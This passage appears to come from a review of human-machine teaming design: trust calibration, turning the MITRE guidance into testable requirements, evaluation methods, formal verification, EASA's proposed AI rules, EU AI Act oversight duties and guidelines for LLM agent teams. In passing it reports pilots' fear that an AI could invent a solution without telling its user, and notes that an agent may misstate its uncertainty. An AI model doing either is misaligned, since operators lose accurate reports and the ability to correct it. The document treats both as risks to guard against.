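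None of these averages measures whether trust was deserved. A factor that raises trust in a good machine may raise it as much in a bad one, so a designer cannot calibrate trust by adding everything that correlates with it.

Results on correct reliance are less encouraging. Attempts to improve it, such as adding explanations, helped in seven of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so experienced operators might respond differently. Transparency has similarly mixed effects on trust.

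Confidence displays can fail to bring trust into line with capability when their ratings vary too little. The ship-steering program Caskade gave ratings in a narrow range, so large differences in capability appeared as small differences in confidence, which invited what Lee and See call poor resolution. Designers can check for this before any user sees the display by grouping past recommendations by confidence rating and counting how many in each group were right.

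What people trust a machine for also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision, talked with a conversational AI and then decided again. Across the conditions, 38 to 44 percent switched from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and it did so weakly (a standardized coefficient of 0.21, p = .040). A friendly manner might therefore improve other kinds of trust without changing what people do. The switching rates show that participants followed the AI but don't measure whether they were right to do so.

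Operators' confidence in themselves also affects how much they rely on a machine. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. Drivers who know the streets can navigate without the aid and can spot more of its mistakes. The same detector may therefore need different training materials for a local search team and for one new to the area.

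### Errors and recovery

Trust depends heavily on a machine's worst behavior and on people's first experience of it. In one experiment that Lee and See reviewed, people who began with unreliable automation still trusted and used it less after it improved. This may be partly because people who distrust a machine stop using it and so do not see it get better.

Researchers call attempts to restore trust after a failure "trust repair". The MITRE guide's main contribution is a requirement that automation explain its errors, so that people are less likely to abandon it. An explanation is useful if it tells operators when the error will recur. For example, "I missed the target because of glare on the water" lets them watch for glare. An apology might also raise trust, but it could lead to overtrust if the machine has not changed and the operator has learned nothing about its limits.

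There is little evidence for particular methods of repairing trust. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) noted that researchers did not fully understand how trust changes while people use a system. If a machine has improved after a failure, one sensible approach would be to let it make recommendations in the background while people do the work, and then show them how often it was right. This would give operators new evidence without asking them to depend on a system they distrust.

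Errors that a person would never make can be especially damaging to trust. Holder, Huang and colleagues report in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that users judge software harshly when it labels a flagpole as a person. These users seem to hold the software to a human standard, but the same software may still be better than a tired operator at spotting someone in a large, cluttered picture.

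Training can prevent some of these surprises. Holder and colleagues warn that vendors often train users with data polished for demonstrations, which shows what the system does especially well. They recommend training with real data from the place where users will work with the system, and showing users its failures before they encounter them on the job. Lee and See's review offers some support, reporting that pilots who knew a tool for predicting other aircraft's paths was not fully reliable divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data.

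A software update can make this learning out of date. Operators who have discovered that a detector fails over water may go on checking every scene after an update fixes the problem, or may miss a new weakness it introduced. Holder and colleagues say that users often have to accept on "blind faith" that an update is an improvement, or make a laborious comparison by hand. Release notes would be more useful if they listed what operators should now check more and what they can check less.

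### Common ground

Common ground also requires information to go from the operator to the machine. An example in the MITRE guide is a planning tool with a window where the planner and the software each list their top three threats. If the planner lists an ambush and the software lists a flood, the difference is visible before either makes a plan based on its own list. The planner may have overlooked the weather report, or the software may lack a report of enemy movements.

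Holder and colleagues call this exchange bi-directional transparency. By their definition, both people and AI agents must be able to get the information they need about the team and its work, understand it, and predict what will happen next. They describe a project that applied this to software acting as a junior cybersecurity analyst. The designers listed what data, reasoning and predictions the software would need and produce, and how uncertain each was. They then worked out how a human analyst would have to interact with that information to understand the situation.

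For the drone search, a similar list would include the operator's current goal (such as checking a school first), who is responsible for approving sightings, how many more pictures the operator can handle, and local knowledge such as which buildings were empty. Some of this changes by the minute, so the MITRE guide requires automation to be able to query the operator, recognize when to ask for help, and watch for signs that the operator is becoming overloaded.

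The machine also needs to learn from disagreements. If an operator rejects a sighting because the "person" is a shop mannequin, software that records only the rejection cannot distinguish this correction from an operator's mistake. Letting operators choose from a short list of reasons would help, although people under pressure may pick whichever is at the top. Holder and colleagues say that researchers still need to find good ways for people to justify their actions to a machine. Developers might be able to use reasons that the software cannot.

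Some evidence suggests that sharing a team's plan and roles helps people coordinate with machines. In *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems*, Evertsz and Thangarajah (2020) had participants play the strategy game StarCraft alongside computer-controlled characters. The interface showed diagrams of the team's objective and how it divided into roles, when they were relevant. Participants worked significantly better with the characters when they had this information.

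The experiment supports telling people what the team is doing and what their own part is. It does not show that participants trusted the characters more appropriately. A game also has clearer goals than most real operations. The experiment tested information going from the machine to people, and Holder and colleagues note that far fewer studies have examined the other direction. Designers therefore have less evidence about what a machine gains from information about its operator.

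### The cost of monitoring operators

A machine can get information about its operator through questions, by recording how the operator does the task, or through sensors that track signals such as heart rate and eye movements. Answering questions takes the operator's time. Sensors avoid this, but they cost money, may be uncomfortable, and measure workload only indirectly. For example, an operator's heart rate can rise because there are too many pictures to check or because of physical exertion.

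False alarms are a problem when monitoring operators as well as when detecting targets. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 5 percent of a shift, and a monitor detects 80 percent of those minutes but also flags 10 percent of the others. In 1,000 minutes, it will correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so about 70 percent of its warnings will be false. If the software takes over a task at each warning, most takeovers will interrupt someone who was coping. The monitor would be better suited to triggering something harmless, such as a delay in routine messages.

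Monitoring can also damage the operator's trust in the organization. Records of fatigue, errors and slow responses could help a drone adjust its alerts, but a manager could also use them to decide whom to discipline. Operators who suspect this have a reason to hide strain or avoid asking for help, which would make the data less accurate. An organization could reduce the problem by deleting the records at the end of each shift and keeping them out of performance reviews.

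Designers can start with less intrusive sources than sensors. The search software already records how many pictures are waiting and how long the oldest has waited. The operator can choose the current priority from a short list and press a button to hold everything except urgent sightings. An overloaded operator may forget the button, so the software could offer to hold messages when the queue grows. Designers would then need evidence that sensors improve on the queue data and the button by enough to justify their cost.

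## How do engineers turn general guidance into requirements and test the result?

An engineer has to fit general requirements to a particular job before anyone can build or test them. To do this, McDermott and colleagues interview people who know the job, sort what they say by theme, and write requirements from the sorted notes.

### Interviewing the experts

The MITRE guide recommends interviewing at least three to five experts for each role, so that one person's experience does not skew the results. A system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager therefore needs at least nine interviews.

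Each interview lasts about 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned system and asks about the expert's hardest tasks, the automation they already use, and a difficult situation they have faced, such as losing communications. The interviewer spends the remaining hour on questions based on the themes, asking about a time when the expert was confused about what a system was doing (observability) and when the system tends to give unreliable information (calibrated trust). Experts also say which tasks they would and would not give to a robot colleague.

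Asking about real incidents is sensible because people often describe their work too vaguely to help a designer. Someone might say only that they enforce the schedule, but when asked about a night the schedule failed, they may explain which warning came too late.

Experts may still find it hard to predict how they would work with automation they have never used. McDermott's team also advises interviewers to reassure experts that the automation will not replace them. An interviewer can't always honestly promise that, and experts who doubt the reassurance may not speak openly.

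A project with less time can shorten the interviews or cover fewer themes. Before interviewing Army battalion staff about a planning tool, McDermott's team chose the six most relevant of the ten themes. Leaving themes out makes it easier to miss a problem that belongs to one of the other four.

### Sorting the notes

Analysts then "code" the notes by labeling each useful statement with the themes it concerns. McDermott and colleagues recommend giving each statement no more than two or three labels and including enough context for it to make sense alone. For example, a note that the software takes terrain into account is little use unless it also records that the question was about calculating movement times.

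In formal research, two people usually code the same notes separately and measure how often they agree. McDermott's team considers this too slow for most requirements projects. That is reasonable, but another analyst might then produce a different list, especially since the themes overlap. If several analysts divide the interviews, the guide suggests that they at least start by coding the same one and discussing their disagreements.

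A project short of time can limit its requirements to the themes that came up most often or those that seem likely to matter most. Frequency is an unreliable sign of importance, because a theme comes up more often if the interviewer asks more questions about it. A dangerous failure that only one expert has seen may also matter more than a display that annoys everyone.

### Writing the requirements

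An engineer working from the top down starts with a general requirement and uses the interviews to make it specific. For example, one general requirement for directability is that operators be able to redirect the automation's tasks to achieve their goals. For an autonomous telescope, the engineer searches the interview notes for tasks an operator might need to redirect and writes a requirement for each. McDermott and colleagues give two such requirements: the operator must be able to change the telescope's scan pattern, and to redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome.

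An engineer working from the bottom up starts by grouping similar statements from the experts. In the interviews about the Army planning tool, one comment was that users would want to check the facts before the system generated orders. McDermott's team turned this into a user story about a planner who wants access to the information sources behind tasking orders, whether a person or a computer supplied the information.

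A user story normally states who wants something, what they want and why. It suits teams that develop software in short cycles, but a "shall" statement is easier to test. The planner's story leaves out the reason, which the original comment implied: planners wanted to check facts before issuing an order. A developer who knew this would probably show the sources beside the draft order rather than in an archive.

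A project can work both from the top down, which is more likely to catch needs that no expert mentioned, and from the bottom up, which is more likely to catch needs that McDermott's team did not foresee.

Engineers can then check the list for gaps. Mavridou and colleagues tested their categories on a second collection, of 448 requirements from 19 sources. Only one concerned recovery from failure, three starting or restarting the system, and four overriding it or shutting it down. Another 15 concerned staying safe when something goes wrong. None required a decision aid to disclose its limits. Engineers should therefore ask about failures, restarts and handoffs even if no expert brings them up. Mavridou and colleagues suggest using their categories alongside the MITRE interview questions.

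McDermott and colleagues wrote their instructions for specialists who already know how to interview users. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European aviation project, offers a simpler method for engineers without that training. The engineers map the existing tasks, divide the work between people and the machine, and look for risks in the new arrangement. The aim is to get 80 percent of the results for 20 percent of the cost, but this is a rule of thumb, not a measured outcome.

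### Adding a threshold

The telescope requirement is still too vague, because a dome control hidden three menus deep would satisfy it. Suppose the interviews show that the dome starts to block the view 20 seconds after it begins to move, and that astronomers mainly want to stop it when a faulty wind gauge has triggered the closure. Using these invented figures, an engineer could write four testable requirements:

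1. The telescope shall notify the operator within 2 seconds of starting to close the dome, and give the reason.
2. The dome shall stop within 3 seconds of the operator's command.
3. In a simulator, operators doing their normal work shall stop at least 90 percent of unnecessary closures before the dome blocks the view.
4. In the same test, operators shall allow at least 90 percent of necessary closures to continue.

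The time limits leave the operator at least 15 seconds (20 − 2 − 3) to notice the message, understand it and respond. A tester can check both limits with a stopwatch, but needs operators to take part in testing the other two requirements. Without the requirement about necessary closures, operators could pass the test by stopping every closure, which would expose the telescope to storms.

The tester also has to decide how many trials to run. If operators really stop 90 percent of unnecessary closures, the chance that they will stop all of them in 29 independent trials is about 5 percent:

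0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Twenty-nine successes in a row would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is above 90 percent. Five successes out of five would rule out only rates below about 55 percent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Three to five experts may be enough to discover what operators need, but they are too few to show that operators can use the resulting system. The trials should also involve several operators, since one very good astronomer could pass all 29.

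A contractor may object that these results depend on people whom the buyer selects and trains. The contract could deal with this by specifying who will take part in the test and how much training they will receive.

### MACHINA: interviews about a telescope network

*Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) adapted the MITRE interviews for MACHINA, a US Space Force prototype that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes. An operator enters an objective, such as tracking a satellite, and the software turns it into requests to particular telescopes.

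The researchers held 60-minute interviews with future users and with people who test the system during development, and identified 22 needs. Operators wanted to know why the software had chosen a schedule, and one wanted to play the schedule forward because observations often failed for reasons users could not see. Missed observations are routine, so operators wanted to choose which ones were important enough for an alert.

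Operators also wanted to set priorities themselves, and one wanted final approval before a schedule ran. They might have information the software lacked, such as news of a political event or a change in the commander's intentions. In the MITRE example, operators redirected a telescope by changing its scan pattern or stopping its dome. An engineer who copied that example for MACHINA would have missed the control over priorities and schedules that its operators cared about most.

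The sample was small, and Fitzgerald and colleagues mention eight interviewees in their text but list seven in a table. Only one interviewee came from GEODSS, a network of telescopes that tracks distant satellites, although the MITRE guide recommends at least three experts per role. Four others took part in a group interview, so they may have influenced one another.

The published needs are not yet testable requirements. For example, "need to know MACHINA's rationale" does not specify how much of the rationale the operator needs or how quickly they must be able to find it. The researchers recommended interviewing users again once developers had implemented the system. Until someone does so, the study doesn't show whether giving operators what they asked for helps them.

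### Drone Response: building the themes into software

Cleland-Huang and colleagues went further toward a working system with Drone Response, which builds eight of the themes into a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. A search for someone drowning in a river shows roughly how the loop works:

1. **Monitoring:** a drone collects video of the river and detects what may be a person.
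2. **Analysis:** the software calculates how confident it is that the object is a person. It also calculates a reliability score, which allows for blurred images and for conditions unlike those in its training data.
3. **Planning:** the software uses the scores to decide whether the drone can act alone or should ask for help.
4. **Execution:** if the drone needs help, it alerts a person, who watches the video and confirms or rejects the sighting. If nobody responds in time, the software records this and the decision returns to the drone.

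Returning the decision to the drone when no one responds is a weak point. The drone asked for help because its judgment was unreliable, and the lack of a response does not make it more reliable. It might be safer for the drone to keep the object in view and ask someone else. Engineers would also have to set how long the drone waits, which could be very short if someone is drowning.

The software also supports observability by showing each drone's current task in a diagram. To direct attention, it always displays essential alerts but shows others only if the total stays within a limit. It also explains changes by filling in a template with the event, the action and the reason. For example, a drone might report that it has descended 8 meters because mist limited its view.

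The interface also disables controls that cannot work at the moment, such as a request for video from a drone that is flying home with its cameras off. This prevents some mistakes, but an operator may wonder why a button has stopped working, so the interface should probably explain that too.

Cleland-Huang's team also considered how a person and a drone might repeatedly override each other. Reflections from the river could disrupt the drone's sensors and cause it to start an emergency landing. If the operator ordered it to climb, it could start landing again once its autonomy resumed. The team proposes detecting this cycle and restricting the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it. They list implementation, testing and deployment as the last step of their design process, but treat the details as outside the scope of their paper.

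### Evaluating a prototype

McDermott and colleagues also turned the themes into questions for evaluating an existing system, and tried them in the July 2017 evaluation of Advanced IMPACT. The findings included praise for the progress bar, but the system gave no reason for starting plays and did not explain why it could not meet an operator's optional constraints. Operators could pause or cancel a play quickly, but needed a faster way to move vehicles between plays. The software automatically rerouted vehicles around newly restricted airspace.

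McDermott's team originally designed the evaluation as a questionnaire. The first few answers were useful, but later ones became shorter and less informative, so the team recommends interviews instead. If a user says the available vehicles should be more prominent on the screen, for example, an interviewer can ask what that would look like. This advice comes from one trial rather than a measured comparison of the two formats. In the questionnaire results, a lack of complaints about the last few themes may only mean that people were tired of writing.

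The team got useful answers from project staff who had watched operators use the system. Asking staff helps when operators are hard to find, but staff who helped build a system may be slower to see its faults.

The 14 heuristics from Jalaeian and colleagues let design specialists look for problems before operators try the system. They grew out of ten machine requirements listed in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023). Like McDermott's team before them, Morey's team attributed the limited effect of 40 years of research partly to a failure to turn it into tools for designers.

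The heuristics cover five things teams do: detect events, make sense of them, adapt, see a situation from different perspectives, and coordinate. One heuristic for detecting events is that users should be able to identify each relevant signal among the others. An alarm that is easy to hear in a quiet office might be inaudible when three others are sounding, so an evaluator should test the alarms together.

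Evaluators' reasons for their scores are more useful than an average. A design with thirteen 5s (the top score) and a single 1 averages 4.7, but the 1 might be for an alarm that nobody can hear.

### Measuring the whole team

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a briefing from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes measuring the person, the machine and the team separately. It argues that testers should not judge a team only by whether it completes its mission. The briefing divides the team's measures into three groups. The table applies these groups to the search for earthquake survivors, with tests invented for illustration.

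| Group | What it covers | Some of the measures | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the team can do before the test starts | Clear roles, compatible knowledge of the mission | Ask the operator who has to approve a sighting, and check that the software has the same rule |
| Interaction | How its members work together during the test | Accuracy of shared information, transfer of workload, intervention in each other's work | Count the handoffs after which nobody is controlling a drone |
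| Performance | What the team achieves | Success, speed, efficiency, good decisions in varied conditions | Record how many survivors the team finds, and how quickly, in clear air and in smoke |

Suppose the team finds every survivor, but the records show that after three handoffs nobody was controlling the drone. The drones happened to be over empty streets, so the mistakes did no harm. A tester who looked only at the result would miss a problem that could lead to a death in the next search.

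Wojton and colleagues cite research suggesting that intervening in a teammate's work improves performance up to a point and then harms it. Testers therefore can't assume that an intervention is a sign of either good teamwork or failure.

The briefing defines dozens of measures but gives no passing scores, so each project has to set its own. Wojton and colleagues say the framework can show whether a team is effective in general, not just at the task observed. This claim seems too strong, because people who coordinate well in an easy search may not do so in a hard one.

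### Proving that a team follows its rules

Even extensive testing covers only some of the situations a team might face. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to check every situation that a model allows. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a human pilot and an autonomous co-pilot in a simulated aircraft for short city flights. It examines what happens when a position sensor becomes unreliable and when a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad.

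The co-pilot's behavior is based on crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to work together. For example, the co-pilot waits for the pilot to acknowledge important information and leaves the final decision to the pilot.

The aircraft has three sources of position data: GPS, a laser sensor and a motion sensor. The software considers a source reliable if its reading is close enough to that of at least one other source. The researchers specified nine properties that the team should have. One is that the co-pilot must not switch sources if the pilot disagrees that the current one is unreliable.

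Three of the other properties state that no source can be the only reliable one. This follows from the definition, because if GPS is close to the laser sensor, the laser sensor is also close to GPS, so both count as reliable. The number of reliable sources must therefore be zero, two or three. A weakness of this definition is that two sources that are wrong in the same way would both count as reliable, while the correct one might not.

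The researchers proved that the team has all nine properties if the pilot and the co-pilot each behave as specified. They then translated the co-pilot's software into a form that a verification program could check, and ran 24 queries on the unreliable sensor and 26 on the aborted landing.

Verification and simulation together revealed nine errors. Five were in the co-pilot's design, two in the translation, one in the co-pilot's requirements and one in the assumptions about the pilot. In one case, the software did not follow the specification, although the proof about the specification was correct. The co-pilot could recommend switching to another sensor without the required check that the sensor was reliable.

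Verification can also go wrong. One incorrectly declared variable allowed the program to "prove" properties that should have failed. Engineers can guard against this by checking that the program fails to prove a few statements they know are false.

The biggest limitation is the assumption that the pilot always responds to a warning about a sensor. Designers can enforce some assumptions through the interface, for example by disabling the abort button when the aircraft is not landing, but they can't force a busy pilot to answer. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes later work that also analyzed faults such as a delayed response from the pilot. The researchers also let the co-pilot learn how early the pilot wanted warnings about a sensor, and proved that it still met every requirement.

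Engineers need both proofs and trials with people. For the telescope, they could prove that the dome's software always obeys a stop command, but they would need a trial to find out whether astronomers give the command in time.

### Has anyone tested the guidance itself?

No published study seems to have compared systems built with the MITRE guide to similar systems built without it. The work on MACHINA, Drone Response and Advanced IMPACT included no such comparison. Nobody knows, then, whether or how much the guide improves a system, or whether it works better than ordinary interviews and user testing. A project that conducts and analyzes nine or more interviews still has to test its own system with operators, because it can't assume that the result will be better.

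In a fair comparison, design teams would build the same tool with the same budget, and half of them, chosen at random, would use the guide. Operators would then try the tools without knowing which teams had used the guide. Each group would need several teams because a single skilled designer could easily affect the result more than the guide does. The expense may be why nobody has run such a study.

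A cheaper study could start with an existing prototype, fix the problems an evaluation found, and compare operators' performance before and after. For example, the developers of Advanced IMPACT could display a reason for each play the system starts, then measure how quickly and accurately operators decide whether to let it continue. This would show whether the changes helped, but not whether a simpler method would have found the same problems.

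## What do regulators and newer guides ask of AI that learns and converses?

The MITRE guide's requirements are based on research that ends in 2016, before the large language models behind today's chatbots came into use. Regulators and researchers have since written guidance for AI that learns its behavior from data and, in some cases, talks with its users. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, is turning its guidance into rules. Manufacturers will have to follow those rules once they are final, whereas contractors can ignore the MITRE guide.

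### How EASA classifies AI

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share work with their users. The table adds a made-up example of each level.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Collects and analyzes information, with no user involved and no link to a decision | Software cleans up recorded engine data |
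| 1: augmentation and assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyze it or decide | Software recommends an airport for a diversion, and the crew chooses |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Software enters the new route, and the crew can cancel it |
| 3: advanced automation | Runs an operation with little or no human intervention at the time | A cargo drone diverts with nobody watching it |

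At Level 1 (assistance), the person makes the decision, while Level 2 (teaming) systems "automatically take decisions under human oversight" (EASA, 2024).

In practice, a Level 1 system can need as much care as a Level 2 system if its users rarely disagree with it. The software that steered airline pilots toward Hanover, for example, was only an assistant.

EASA also divides Level 2. In cooperation (2A), the AI helps with the person's goal under a fixed division of work. In collaboration (2B), the person and the AI work toward a shared goal and can change who does what as they go, so each needs to know how the other sees the situation. Level 3 is divided similarly. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez explains in Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* that people can override a 3A system but not a 3B system.

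### The 2024 concept paper

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a 283-page concept paper, sets objectives for companies that want approval for AI. EASA does not consider it definitive guidance but can refer to it in individual certification projects. The paper covers only machine learning, in which software learns from examples, and leaves large language models to later editions.

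The paper separates explanations by audience. Some are for engineers during development and investigators after a flight. Operational explainability is for people working with the system while they use it. Suppose a camera system for guiding landings mistakes glare for runway markings. An engineer needs to know which parts of the image caused the error, but a pilot on approach mainly needs to know that the guidance is unreliable.

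Under operational explainability, the applicant has to identify which outputs need explaining and explain them clearly. The detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the user should be able to ask for more. The applicant also has to time the explanation to suit the urgency of the situation and indicate how reliable the output is. The attention to timing is welcome because explanations can slow people down, as they did the ship navigators.

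Under other objectives, a Level 2 system should support a shared picture of the situation, request a cross-check when procedures call for one, and be able to propose a better plan and handle a refusal. If it uses speech, it should recognize when the user may have misunderstood. Its design should make user errors less likely and limit the damage they do. When the system fails, it should help the user diagnose and deal with the failure.

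Some of these objectives will be hard to test, for the same reason as the MITRE requirements that automation "understand" its users. A tester could give pilots ambiguous messages and count how many misunderstandings the software catches. But if a pilot misunderstands a message and answers "okay", the software has little evidence of the misunderstanding.

### From guidance to rules

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* reports that they cover assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that learns from data, whether it assists people or teams with them. EASA left generative AI for later, according to its announcement, reposted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The proposal is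 therefore more relevant to a camera that recognizes runways than to an assistant that chats with the crew.

EASA told Halldale that it would not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Developers would have to train it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. They would also have to define the system's operating conditions, show that the training and test data represent them, and monitor its performance after release. Freezing the software makes testing more useful because the results apply to the version people are using.

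The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, and it considers systems unsuitable if nobody can trace how they reach decisions. It also fears that AI at the limits of its abilities could invent a solution without telling the user.

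The pilots' objection applies to all Level 2 systems, since they make some decisions themselves. It is persuasive when the crew has time to decide, but less so in an emergency like the F-22's dive. However, Auto GCAS calculates its maneuver from a terrain map and does not depend on learned behavior.

Training company CAE described the proposal to Halldale more favorably, as a way to make AI meet safety expectations by design. But CAE belonged to the group that helped develop it, along with the US Federal Aviation Administration, Amazon, Thales and Boeing, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Mitchell advised flight schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now. Mitchell said EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and none of 3B systems until 2050.

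EASA originally allowed three months for comments, but its list of consultations shows that the period ran until March 10, 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled a second proposal for the first quarter of 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for particular fields of aviation. It scheduled another for the fourth quarter to cover remaining fields such as aerodromes.

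The work is running late. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on September 10 that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal. The plan scheduled a final decision on the first specifications for 2027.

EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper in June and took comments until August 12. The draft adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (software that works from explicit rules and knowledge).

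### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

EASA's proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in transport among the "high-risk" uses of AI. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

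- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties correspond closely to observability, calibrated trust and directability in the MITRE guide, and they vary as much in how easy they are to check. A tester can press a stop button, but can't see whether a tired operator is still aware of relying on the system too much. EASA similarly says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the role a design gives people is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

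Article 14 applies to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that later aviation rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, sets responding to those requirements as the first objective. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as that response.

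A Level 3B system is hard to reconcile with Article 14, since people can't override it. The words "appropriate and proportionate" may allow such a system, for example if letting people override it would be more dangerous than not. EASA would still have to explain what replaces human oversight.

The AI Act has also been delayed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 mainly provided more time. According to IntuitionLabs, the high-risk rules now apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from December 2, 2027, and to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I from August 2, 2028.

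### Guidelines for teams with language-model agents

EASA's current proposal leaves out conversational AI, but *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2026) addresses it. The paper, presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, gives 24 guidelines. An LLM agent is software that uses a large language model to plan and carry out tasks, often with other tools, and that people instruct in ordinary language.

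Yurrita's team began with a workshop for 15 experts, who watched a video of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that performs tasks on websites. The experts turned older design guidelines into requirements for a similar agent that could work in a team. The researchers then searched a computing library, found 241 papers and kept the 93 that reported empirical research. They extracted 481 recommendations from these papers, many of them overlapping, and combined them with the workshop's ideas into 27 guidelines. Ten more experts reviewed the guidelines, and the researchers then merged some, leaving 24.

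Each guideline is for one or more of four parties: the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer and the organization. McDermott and colleagues write mainly for designers, so this is a useful addition. A designer can't make an employer train its staff, for example, although a good interface may be little help to people without training. Four of the guidelines show how the responsibilities fit together:

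- **Provide information for checking the output.** The agent should give its data sources, indicate uncertainty and offer a way to give feedback. An earlier version asked for "explanations", but Yurrita's team changed the word after experts warned that explanations could make people rely on the agent too much.
- **Use prompts to verify the output.** The person should question the agent in ways that expose errors. A planner might ask which source gives the capacity of a bridge, then open that source. This depends on another guideline, under which the organization trains people to write effective prompts.
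- **Correct agents that stray from the team's goals.** If the commander wants the safest route and the agent keeps optimizing for speed, someone has to notice and redirect it. To make this possible, a companion guideline asks for the agent's work to be visible as it proceeds.
- **Consider the effect of personality and embodiment.** The agent should seem as competent as it is. The original aim was to make it seem more competent, until experts questioned whether that was desirable.

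Designers can put the agent's guidelines into its training or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Yurrita and colleagues assume that the underlying model can follow these guidelines. That is a large assumption for safety-critical work. An agent told to state its uncertainty may not do so, or may state it inaccurately, so engineers still have to test its behavior.

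In the evaluation, experts read about an agent causing a problem and suggested how the guidelines could have prevented it. They generally found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work but less so to travel and health assistants, where one person asks for help and there may be no lasting team. Nobody used the guidelines to build an agent, so the evaluation didn't test whether they improve a team's work. Each of the two rounds had only five experts, and the researchers discarded one expert's answers because of signs of fatigue.

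One guideline suggests that agents adapt to people's emotional needs "when appropriate", which needs particular care in Europe because the AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces. The ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban does not cover software that checks whether a pilot is tired.

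### How do the documents compare?

| | Legal force | What the user must see | Who has authority | How to show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE guide | None, unless a contract adopts its requirements | The machine's status, reasoning, plans, reliability and limits | The operator, although one recommendation allows machine authority in some time-critical decisions | Tests that each project devises |
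| EASA's concept paper and NPA 2025-07 | None yet as rules; EASA plans a decision in 2027 | Limits, reliability, and explanations suited to the task and the time available | The person at Level 1; at Level 2 the AI makes some decisions under human oversight | Evidence for the regulator about data, training, testing, human factors and performance in service |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but it reaches aviation through aviation rules | Enough to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output | A person who can override or stop the system | A formal assessment of the product; for aircraft, aviation certification |
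| AAMAS guidelines | None | Sources, uncertainty and the progress of the work | People overall, though control may shift during a task | No set test; organizations should audit their teams periodically |

The MITRE guide has the most detailed advice about what to display, and EASA's documents require the most evidence. An engineer designing a cockpit assistant could take candidate features from the MITRE guide and use EASA's objectives to plan how to prove that those features work.

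### Faults that nobody listed

The National Academies committee observed that most methods for writing requirements assume software that performs the same way every time. Such software may perform badly, but testers can find out when it does. Software that learns from data may reason in ways its designers don't know, and may struggle with data that differs only slightly from its training data.

This makes it hard to follow MITRE's basic advice that a system show where it is reliable. The notice about targets over land and water is possible because someone tested the two separately. If a learned survivor detector fails when brick dust covers people's clothes, and nobody tested for dust, the display cannot warn about it. The display can still list the conditions that developers tested, and it can warn when a picture looks unlike the training data, as Drone Response does with its reliability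 score. The operator then at least knows when the published accuracy may not apply.

Laboratory accuracy can also be a poor guide to usefulness. The committee describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The developers discovered the causes only in the field.

Even a frozen system can become less accurate if the world changes, a problem known as concept drift. A detector trained on one region's vehicles may miss those in another. The committee recommends tracking such changes, auditing the data and models periodically, and keeping a record of errors and surprises. It also thinks the US Air Force needs a workforce to maintain AI, as it has one for aircraft.

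Conversational systems are also harder to test because many can answer the same question differently each time. If an agent handles an instruction correctly 90 percent of the time, a single test will miss the fault nine times out of ten. Ten independent repetitions would reveal it about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Testers also need to vary the wording, since a tired operator will not phrase a request the way the test script does.

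### Explanations that don't match the reasoning

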